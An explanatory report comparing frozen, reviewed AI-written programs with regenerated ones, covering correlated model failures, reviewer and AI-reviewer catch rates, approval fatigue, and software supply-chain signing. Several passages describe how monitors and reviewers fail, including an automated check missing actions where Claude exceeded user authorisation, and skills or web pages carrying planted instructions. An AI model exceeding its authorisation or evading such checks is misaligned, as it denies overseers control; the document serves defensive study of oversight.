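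The example assumes that freezing and regeneration start with the same share of faulty programs, that faults in regenerated programs are independent, and that the last three premises hold throughout. It also assumes that a faulty program fails every time, which overstates the benefit of withdrawal. If the fault instead affects one run in 100, as a missing BMI check might, a faulty frozen program would cause about 10 wrong decisions in 1,000 runs, about 8 of them before anyone notices. Withdrawal then reduces the average by about a fifth, compared with 98% in the original example. Freezing still leads to fewer wrong decisions on average, about 0.05 against 0.2 for regeneration, provided that reviewers catch 70% of such faults. They probably catch fewer, since a rare fault is also less likely to show up in their tests.

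### When regeneration comes out ahead

With these assumptions, freezing has the lower average whenever review catches anything at all. The ranking can still reverse in three situations.

One is irreversible harm at first use. If the program sends out all 1,000 decisions on its first night and nobody can recall them, withdrawing it comes too late, and the frozen program again averages 6 faulty decisions. Suppose the insurer can either review a frozen program once or check each regenerated result before it takes effect, but not both. Checking is better if it catches more than 70% of faulty results, because fewer than 6 of the 20 then get through. With both safeguards, freezing is better again. Freezing is also safer than unchecked regeneration when a single faulty run would be a disaster, because 1,000 regenerated runs would almost certainly include one, while the reviewed program has a 0.6%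 chance of causing one.

Another is a frozen fault that nobody notices because it looks like policy. If the program refuses every patient of a certain kind, no decision stands out. Under regeneration, two similar patients may get different answers, and one of them may ask why. Suppose nobody ever notices the frozen fault, but there is a 16% chance that someone notices each faulty regenerated run, and the insurer then rewrites its instructions so that the fault can't recur. Regeneration now also averages about 6 faulty runs, and fewer if that chance is higher.

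The third is one artifact with many users. If 100 insurers share the reviewed program and nobody notices a fault, there is a 0.6% chance that all 100 are wrong on every request. If each insurer froze its own program instead, and the faults were independent, there would be a 45% chance that at least one insurer had a faulty program, but practically no chance that all of them did. The average number of wrong decisions is the same in both cases, but sharing a program may do more harm, because a patient whom one insurer wrongly refuses can sometimes find another, unless they all run the same code. If regeneration averages 20 wrong decisions and the shared program averages 6, regeneration is better when a wrong decision made by every insurer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an isolated one.

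### Shared faults and the independence of new versions

This last worry is an old one about *monoculture*, the reliance of many people on the same software. Sharing a model can have the same effect as sharing a program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so not all of the difference is harm. But applicants whom one model wrongly rejected had less chance of a different result at another firm than the number of firms suggests.

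Supporters of regeneration can reply that it avoids this problem, because each program is written afresh and has its own faults. The calculation above assumes this for the sake of argument. Software engineers once made the same assumption about programs written by different people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

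*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

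About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

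Forty years later, the result also holds for AI systems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs; if the programs failed independently, about 115 would be expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

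Ron and colleagues produced one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so their study can't show what happens when the same model writes the program again. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues come closer in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models write repeated solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and let groups of solutions vote. When all the solutions came from one model, voting among three versions achieved only 27% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 24%. When the solutions came from different models, the share was 44%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases such as the largest allowed input, which are the cases a reviewer would most like a second program to catch.

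The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected also support this. If Devstral-2 had an independent 63.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would get the same result five times in a row on about 11% of tasks. It actually did so on 72.9% of tasks, solving 49.1% every time and failing 23.8% every time.

Changing models helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. In one of the datasets that Kim and colleagues examined, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared patterns in models' writing to find pairs that fail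 differently. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance.

So the 20 faulty runs in the example would probably not be spread evenly. If the coverage terms contain a clause that the model tends to misread, most of the 1,000 programs will misread it, and the same kind of patient will lose out each time. In the extreme case, either every regenerated program has the fault or none does. Unreviewed regeneration then has a 2% chance of getting all 1,000 runs wrong, compared with 0.6% for the reviewed program. The insurer would have the drawbacks of a monoculture without the benefit of review, and it could not fix every run by correcting one program.

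An insurer can get some protection from shared faults without regenerating by freezing two or three programs from different models, running them side by side and sending any case on which they disagree to a person. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound ones can outvote. On the 419 inputs where a large group of programs made the same mistake, many of the votes produced the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Comparing programs exposes only the faults they don't share, so a person still has to read the coverage terms for any clause that they all got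 wrong.

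## What reviewers find and miss before approval

The worked example assumed that a review catches 70% of faulty programs. How realistic that is depends on what the reviewers check. For the prior-authorisation program, they could ask whether the code follows its specification, whether the specification is right, and whether the code does anything else. The program violates its specification by omitting the BMI check. If the specification gave last year's BMI threshold, the code could follow it exactly and still refuse patients whom the insurer now covers. A program could also apply every rule correctly while copying patients' charts into a log that the whole company can read.

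A reviewer can find the missing check by comparing the code with the specification, and tests like those in Trooskens and colleagues' accuracy stage may also reveal it. That comparison misses an outdated threshold that appears in both, so someone who knows the current coverage terms has to read the specification. To find the log, a reviewer has to list everything the program reads, writes and sends, and ask why it needs to do each.

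### How many faults people find

Recent studies of AI-written code mostly measure reviewers' attention rather than how many faults they find. The closest measurement comes from an experiment with human-written code, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). In 72 reviews, 29 professional developers checked small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted faults. Developers who worked from scratch found a median of 50% of the faults in a median of 37 minutes. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 also found a median of 50%, in a median of 42 minutes. In the 48 reviews where developers were not given a complete list of the faults, they found every fault only 12 times.

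Most of the planted faults made the code harder to maintain, and only about a quarter to a third made it do the wrong thing. The share of faults found also differs slightly from the share of faulty programs caught. Still, a 70% catch rate looks optimistic. If review catches only 50% of faulty programs, the frozen program in the worked example has a 1% chance of being faulty. If nobody notices faults in use, it then averages 10 faulty runs in 1,000 instead of 6. That is still half the average for unreviewed regeneration.

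People seem to be worse at finding faults that no requirement mentions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. In one, the assistant wrote profile-update code that took the user's identity from the submitted request instead of the login session, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. The participant noticed at once. Another participant asked the assistant about further security concerns, and it raised one that the participant had not considered. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities. The sample is small, but an insurer should probably not expect reviewers to look for unrequested behaviour unless it asks them to.

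Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code has a limited effect. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a model. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 used it in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. Reviewers of a frozen program should have its specification for the same purpose.

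An insurer can measure its own reviewers by planting known faults in a copy of the program and counting how many they find. It can also estimate how many faults remain by having two people review the program separately. If one finds 6 faults, the other finds 5, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found 8, so about 2 remain. Inspection researchers borrowed this method from biologists, who use it to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers find faults independently, so the true number is higher if both overlook the same difficult faults, as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes.

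### Less attention for each change

In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and the median change had grown from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

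The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But engineers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem. A program that wrongly refuses a few patients a month might run for years without anyone noticing the error.

Public code shows a similar decline. In the repositories of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as AI use grew. This was also true of changes with no sign of AI use, so reviewers don't seem to be neglecting AI-written code in particular. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, although somebody may have read them without commenting. In projects that received changes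 from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' changes were reviewed, compared with 65% of the people's. But among the reviewed changes, people did the reviewing without AI for only 8% of those by agents, compared with 25% of those by human authors. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something.

Freezing eases the shortage of reviewers only if it reduces the number of things that need review. A company that freezes thousands of programs has the same shortage as before.

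### Approving plans

A plan in ordinary language is easier to read than code, so a person without programming skills might review it before an agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. Its initial plan was flawed for three of the tasks. In one, the request involved two currency transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step.

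Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. When the initial plan was sound, their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the task and how much control they had. When it was flawed, the match fell to between 3% and 27%, because participants trusted most plans whether they were sound or not.

Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality across all six tasks, because people also changed correct plans. A correct plan could still lead to a bad result. The initial plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. It got the task right in about 5% of cases when it ran unattended and in about 23% when the participant approved each action.

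### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve commands and file changes as they came up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that they approved 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures alone don't show that users were careless.

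Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing approval requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

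Fewer, larger reviews would avoid some of this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often than requests, and users can more easily compare them with what they wanted. However, people reject plans for many reasons, including a change of mind, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch the bad ones. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people had only six plans to judge and still trusted most of the flawed ones.

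Fatigue also explains only part of what Anthropic's testers missed. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking people less often might stop the share they catch from falling to 5%, but there is no reason to think it would raise that share above the initial 17%. To catch more, reviewers need a specific question to answer and more time for each decision, which freezing a program makes practical.

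Reviewers can also tire during a long review. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s, recommended sessions of no more than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The insurer could split its ten hours into five sessions, with one for the specification alone and another for what the program reads and sends.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they cost little. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort and could run the code and write its own tests. A review by the largest model cost about 9 cents on average.

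Across all settings, the models accepted the wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected the correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). They did better with more effort. The largest model accepted 67% of wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the best result of any setting. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, so they had no obvious reason to make AI review look bad. Faults that an author has deliberately hidden may be even harder to catch. In an earlier test that Shen and colleagues cite, an AI judge detected adversarial security patches with an average accuracy of 55.4%.

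Part of the difficulty was in the specifications. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so a reviewer may have had no fair grounds to reject them for lacking it. When these 32 were excluded, the benefit of higher effort was no longer clear.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this problem with two sets of five short functions, each containing one fault. In one set, the faults were textbook errors, such as getting leap years wrong at the turn of a century, and Claude found all five every time. In the other, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365 when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. Across four models, detection of these faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how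 obscure the convention was. If a coverage rule depends on such a convention, the insurer should write it into the specification and have someone who knows the field confirm it.

AI reviewers do better with narrower questions. The automated check that replaced Claude Code's approval requests has to decide only whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

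### Checking or repeating

An AI reviewer might also accept the author's own account of the work. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a six-step supply chain, with each step handled by an AI agent that filed a report. In half of the runs, he introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. An auditor model then read the reports and had to work out where the fault began. Each agent that raised an alarm could name the step it suspected.

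In 95% of runs, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had already suspected. The agents were sometimes right, so this alone doesn't prove that the auditor failed to check. The clearest evidence comes from runs in which no agent had suspected the true source. With agents based on GPT-4.1 mini, this happened in 59.5% of the faulty runs, and the auditor found the source in only 4.1% of those. A random guess among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. The same auditor was right in 60.3% of those runs when it read the original records instead of the reports.

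Arslan then deleted only the clause that named the suspected step from the reports. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agents had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had been right. Newer auditors showed the same weakness. When the same agents' suggestions were wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

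The auditor also made no accusations in 7,996 runs that had no fault and no alarm. This was the correct response, though Arslan counts it as a sign that the auditor originates almost nothing. The auditor's response to false alarms is more worrying. When an agent raised one in a faultless run, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one agent model and 62.6% with the other.

The experiment simulated tracing faults, not approving programs. Its original hypothesis, about how shared responsibility affects reporting, failed, and the result about the deleted clause came from a later exploratory analysis. But Arslan repeated that result in a simulated software company supply chain, under a plan fixed in advance, and wrong suggestions had a larger effect.

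According to Arslan's main figures, deleting the clause improves overall accuracy if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for sign-off. If 2% of programs are faulty and the author always declares them correct, a reviewer who repeats the author is right 98% of the time and catches none of the faults. An AI reviewer should therefore get the code, the specification and the results of tests that someone else ran, without the author's statement that everything works. Anthropic's automated check similarly sees the user's messages and the commands but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to get something approved.

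Human reviewers can also miss faults that an AI's review left out. In the *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* experiment, developers who received GPT-4's review kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They found few planted faults beyond those it had listed. The researchers recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

### Proofs that a machine can check

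For some properties, a reviewer doesn't have to judge the code at all. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula described how someone can safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The person who will run the program publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read only this area of memory".
2. The author derives from the program a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
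3. The author proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The recipient's software derives the statement again from the program it received, and a small checker goes through the proof step by step.
5. If every step is valid, the recipient runs the program. Otherwise, the recipient rejects it.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The recipient has to trust the checker, the software that derives the statement to be proved, and the logical rules they use, but not the author. If somebody alters the program before it arrives, the proof will usually fail the check. If it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

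Lean, a language for writing proofs, has a similar division of labour. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks every step. In 2026, AI systems wrote long Lean proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. A reviewer can know that such a proof is valid without following it, but still has to read the theorem and its definitions to know what the AI has proved, and confirm that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

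The insurer could ask for a proof that its program never approves a request when the BMI is below 10 or above 100. No valid proof exists for the code in the example, so the proof checker would expose the missing range check even if no reviewer spotted it. The insurer could also ask for a proof that the program sends data only to the model and the decision log, which would partly answer the question of what else the program does.

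The checker doesn't test whether the insurer chose the right theorem. Suppose the theorem is "Every request the program approves meets the coverage terms." A program that denies every request satisfies it. The insurer also needs a theorem that the program approves every request that meets the terms, and a person has to notice that it is missing. Both theorems would concern only the four values that the model extracts, so the model could still misread a chart. Necula's method checks the machine code that runs, but with a proof about source code the insurer must also trust the compiler, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a hidden fault.

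Proofs also let the insurer freeze and review the theorems and the checker instead of the program, provided the theorems cover everything that matters to the insurer. A model can then write a new program for each run, as long as it attaches a valid proof each time. Few organisations have written their rules precisely enough for this, and a reviewer would have to check the translation of coverage terms into theorems.

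## Making sure that what runs is what was reviewed

Suppose the reviewers noticed the missing BMI check, a programmer corrected it, and the insurer approved the prior-authorisation program in January. In June, a server starts a file with the same name from the same folder. Someone may have edited the file since January or updated a library it loads. The January review supports decisions made in June only if the insurer can show that the server is running the program the reviewers read.

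### From approval to execution

The insurer can establish this in four steps:

1. When the review ends, software computes the SHA-256 digest of the final program file.
2. The reviewer signs a short statement that contains the digest and the approval scope.
3. The insurer stores a provenance record with the program: who or what produced it, from which inputs and by which steps.
4. Before every run, a launcher (the software that starts the program) recomputes the digest, checks the signature and the provenance record, and compares the scope with the run it is about to start. If anything doesn't match, the program doesn't start.

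The signed statement might read: "The program with this digest may decide requests for GLP-1 drugs until the end of December. It may read patients' charts and write to the decision log. It must run with the attached list of libraries and the named chart-reading model." The digest and the scope belong in the same statement. If the reviewer signed only the digest, a colleague could put that signature next to a broader scope, and the signature would still be valid.

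| Step | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has the same bytes as the one the reviewers approved | Who approved it, and whether it works |
| Signature | The holder of the reviewer's key vouched for these bytes and this scope | Whether the reviewer read the code, and whether the code is safe |
| Provenance | How the program came about, if the system that kept the record was sound | Whether that process led to a good program |
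| Check at load time | This run starts from the approved bytes, within the limits the launcher can test | What the program will decide |

The launcher must hash the same bytes it then runs. If it checks the file and then reopens it to run it, someone could swap the file in between. Anyone who can replace the launcher or edit its list of authorised reviewers can approve whatever they like, so both need better protection than any single program.

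Some of the scope also needs separate enforcement. If the signed scope forbids the program to send email, the operating system or a sandbox has to block it, because the signed text can't. The launcher can compare the listed libraries with those on the server, but it can hardly check that the program is being used for its stated purpose, since a request for another drug may arrive in the same format.

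### Signed statements and short-lived keys

The usual format for such statements comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto *attestation* is a signed envelope containing the subject's digest, the type of claim and the claim itself. Several parties can attest to the same digest. The reviewer can sign an approval, the test system its results and the build system its provenance, and the launcher can require all three. In-toto defines only the form of the claims, while SLSA, which recommends the format, specifies what a provenance claim must contain.

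Checking many attestations before each run can take a lot of work. A trusted verifier can instead check them once and sign a summary, which SLSA calls a *verification summary attestation*. The launcher then checks only the summary, but it also depends on the verifier.

All of this relies on the signing keys. A reviewer who uses one private key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, an open-source project with backing from Google, GitHub and others, avoids long-lived keys:

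1. The reviewer's software creates a new pair of keys, and the reviewer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
3. The software signs the artifact and discards the private key.
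4. A public log called Rekor stores the digest, the signature and the certificate with a signed timestamp. People can add entries to the log but can't change old ones.

The approval still holds after the 10 minutes, because in June the launcher can use the log to confirm that the reviewer signed while the certificate was valid. The launcher must also check that the account in the certificate is the reviewer's. Otherwise, it would accept a valid signature from anyone with a Google account.

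Sigstore leaves no old key to steal, but someone who takes over the reviewer's account can still sign as the reviewer. The logs would record that signature, but someone has to check them to notice it. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no outside party monitors the logs, and it leaves account owners to watch for certificates they didn't request. The insurer could have software alert each reviewer whenever a new signature appears under their account. The public log would show reviewers' account names, though not the program itself. If the insurer objects to this, it can run its own copy of Fulcio and keep its own log.

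### The SLSA levels

A program often passes through a *build* between review and use. Software compiles the source code into machine code, or packs a script together with its libraries. The reviewers read what went into the build, and the server runs what came out. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels of protection for this step:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
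| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

At level 1, anyone can forge the record. The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in May 2026, when attackers published malicious packages through a software project's own release system, with valid provenance attached. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security firm StepSecurity describing the attestations as level 3. SLSA disputes this in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). It says that the attestations were authentic, but that the build service did not isolate builds as level 3 requires, and that a service that did would have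 blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the published requirements support its account. A valid attestation labelled level 3 doesn't prove that the build service meets level 3, so a buyer has to find out how the service works.

Even a true level 3 shows only that the service faithfully turned the source into a package. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or malicious producers.

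The current version, 1.2, also has levels for the source code. SLSA's *Source* requires version control at level 1, a reliable history with provenance at level 2, and continuously enforced rules at level 3. At level 4, at least two trusted people, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to every change on a protected branch. A "trusted person" has to be human, so a program written by a model and approved by only one employee doesn't meet level 4.

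Two level 4 requirements suit frozen artifacts well. The approval covers only the final revision, so if the programmer corrects the BMI check during the review, someone has to review the correction too. The approval also applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository, so if a colleague copies the approved code into another project, it needs another review there.

### Provenance for a program that a model wrote

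SLSA traces an artifact back to its source, and it counts anything that people wrote or directly reviewed as source. Once a person has reviewed the model's program, the program is source, and the trail can stop there. An insurer that wants to know how the program came about has to keep a further record, with at least:

- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the whole prompt, including the specification and any instructions that the coding tool added;
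- the tools the model could use, and the files and web pages it read;
- the text the model returned, and any changes people made to it;
- who reviewed which digest, when, and against which specification.

These details help most after something goes wrong. If the insurer learns that one version of a model tends to misread a certain kind of clause, it can find every program that version wrote. If the insurer learns that a web page contained planted instructions, it can find the programs whose author had read that page.

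The agent that writes the program shouldn't also write this record, because the record would then be only the agent's account of its own work. An AI reviewer may simply repeat such an account, as Arslan's auditors did. A better arrangement, modeled on SLSA's third build level, is for the platform around the agent to keep the record and for the signing key to stay out of the agent's reach.

An auditor might hope to verify the record by sending the same prompt to the same model and comparing the results. This kind of check works for builds that are *reproducible*, meaning that repeating them with the same inputs gives exactly the same bytes. Anyone with the source can repeat such a build on another machine and compare digests. If the digests differ, something went wrong in one of the two builds.

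An auditor who reruns the prompt and gets a different program can rarely conclude that someone tampered with the original. Thinking Machines' test showed that a model can answer the same prompt with different texts even at temperature zero, so the auditor should expect a mismatch with or without tampering. The new program may be just as good as the old one, but nobody has reviewed it. The provider may also have retired the model by the time of the audit.

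On a fully deterministic system, a match would confirm that the model wrote the text, which might help in an investigation. It would add nothing to the approval, because the reviewers approved the program, not the prompt. The insurer should treat the reviewed text as the starting point and make everything after it reproducible.

### Thompson's compiler

Reviewing the source may still not be enough, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with a hidden addition that takes effect when it compiles the program that checks login passwords. The compiler inserts code that also accepts a password known to the attacker. The source of the login program contains no sign of this code, but a suspicious reader could still find the addition in the source of the compiler.

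Thompson's next step removes that evidence too. Compilers are programs, and people usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. The attacker therefore adds a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the tricks from the source. From then on, every new version compiled with the tampered compiler is also tampered with, even though its source is clean. Reading every line of source for both programs would not reveal the tampering.

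Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not create entirely themselves, and that someone could hide the same attack at a lower level, even in the hardware. Nobody can create everything they run, so the practical question is how to make such tampering visible.

The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, exploited the same gap without a tampered compiler. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. Attackers got into its build system and, as SLSA describes it, installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. The source code that developers saw stayed clean. SolarWinds then signed the tampered program with its own certificate and sent it out as a routine update, which up to 18,000 customers may have installed. Any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the program did come from SolarWinds, which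 had signed it without knowing about the tampering.

Independent rebuilding would probably have exposed this attack. If the build had been reproducible, a separate team building the same source on its own machines would have produced a program that differed from the one on sale. Some groups now rebuild open-source packages and offer their own copies. For closed software, the owner has to give outsiders the source or set up a second build system itself, which SLSA says is unacceptable or too expensive in many cases. SLSA warns that the rebuilders must be truly independent. If they all use Thompson's compiler, they will all get the same tampered program with matching digests.

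David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, proposed a test for that case, called *diverse double-compiling*. It needs the source of the suspect compiler and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies.
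2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new program with one that the suspect compiler produced from its own source.

If the suspect compiler does only what its source says, steps 2 and 3 use two programs that behave identically, so their outputs should match byte for byte. If it adds hidden code, the outputs differ. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one.

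The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows only that the compiler matches its source, so people still have to read the source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant the same trick in two unrelated compilers, which is much harder.

For the insurer's short Python program, the gap between source and running program is small, because the server runs the same text that the reviewers read and the digest covers. The Python interpreter takes the compiler's place, and the insurer can pin its version and use a build that others have reproduced.

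A prose skill is harder to verify because a model turns the text into actions, and reading the text doesn't show what training has put into the model. Wheeler's test has no counterpart for prose skills. An insurer can't retrain a commercial model and compare the weights, and two different models given the same skill will behave differently even if neither contains hidden behavior.

### Fixing everything the program loads

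A program's digest doesn't cover its libraries, so the insurer also has to freeze those and any libraries they load. An artifact's *dependency closure* is the artifact together with everything it loads or calls, directly or indirectly.

Programmers usually ask for a library by name and a range of acceptable versions. A *lockfile* records which version they got. In an example from Deno, a system for running JavaScript, a programmer requests version "^5.6.2" of a text-formatting library called chalk, which means 5.6.2 or any later version that still begins with 5. The lockfile records that the request led to 5.6.2, along with a hash of the package. When another computer installs the program, it gets that same version, and the hash exposes any change to the package's contents.

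Somebody could edit the lockfile, so the reviewer's signed statement should include its digest. That digest indirectly covers every library the lockfile lists, because changing a library would change its hash, which would change the lockfile.

SLSA levels can't replace this list. A program built at level 3 may load a library built at level 0, because SLSA rates each artifact separately. Requiring every dependency to meet the same level would have forced everyone to begin with the oldest and least risky components. SLSA provenance also lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis.

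The lockfile doesn't preserve the libraries either. The maintainer of the Mimemagic package withdrew versions of it without warning. The insurer should therefore keep its own copies of the libraries. It can also pack the program, the libraries, Python and much of the operating system into a *container image*, which has a single digest.

Two things remain outside. One is the chart-reading model, if a provider runs it. The insurer can hash the weights of a model on its own servers, but with a hosted model it gets only a version name and the provider's assurance that the name still refers to the same model. The best it can do is choose a version the provider promises not to change and regularly rerun a fixed set of test charts.

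The other is anything the program or skill fetches while it runs. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a demonstration by the security firm AIR in which an approved skill relied on outside content that changed after the review. If the insurer's program needs an outside document, such as a table of drug codes, the insurer can store a copy and include its digest in the approval. If the program needs live data, the reviewers have to treat it as untrusted input and ask what the worst possible content could make the program do.

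### Approving a name or a version

People tend to trust a tool by its name. SLSA's source rules distinguish a *revision*, which is one fixed snapshot of the files, from a *named reference*, such as "main" or "latest", which can point to a different revision tomorrow. In some systems, even a label like "v1.2.3" can be changed to point to another revision unless someone locks it. An approval of "the PDF skill" or "the main branch" therefore also covers future versions that the reviewer hasn't seen.

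This matters a good deal for agent skills because one approval can give them so much authority. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "single-approval persistent trust model", in which a user approves a skill once and its instructions then carry authority without the user being asked about each action. They count this among the format's structural weaknesses, which they don't expect gradual improvements to fix. If the approval also covers any later version with the same name, whoever controls the next version gets the same authority.

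A skill may declare what it needs, but the skill specification doesn't require the software that runs it to enforce the declaration. The same SKILL.md file may run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation too. Testing the skill in the sandbox reveals little about the harm it could do elsewhere, so the approval has to specify the environment.

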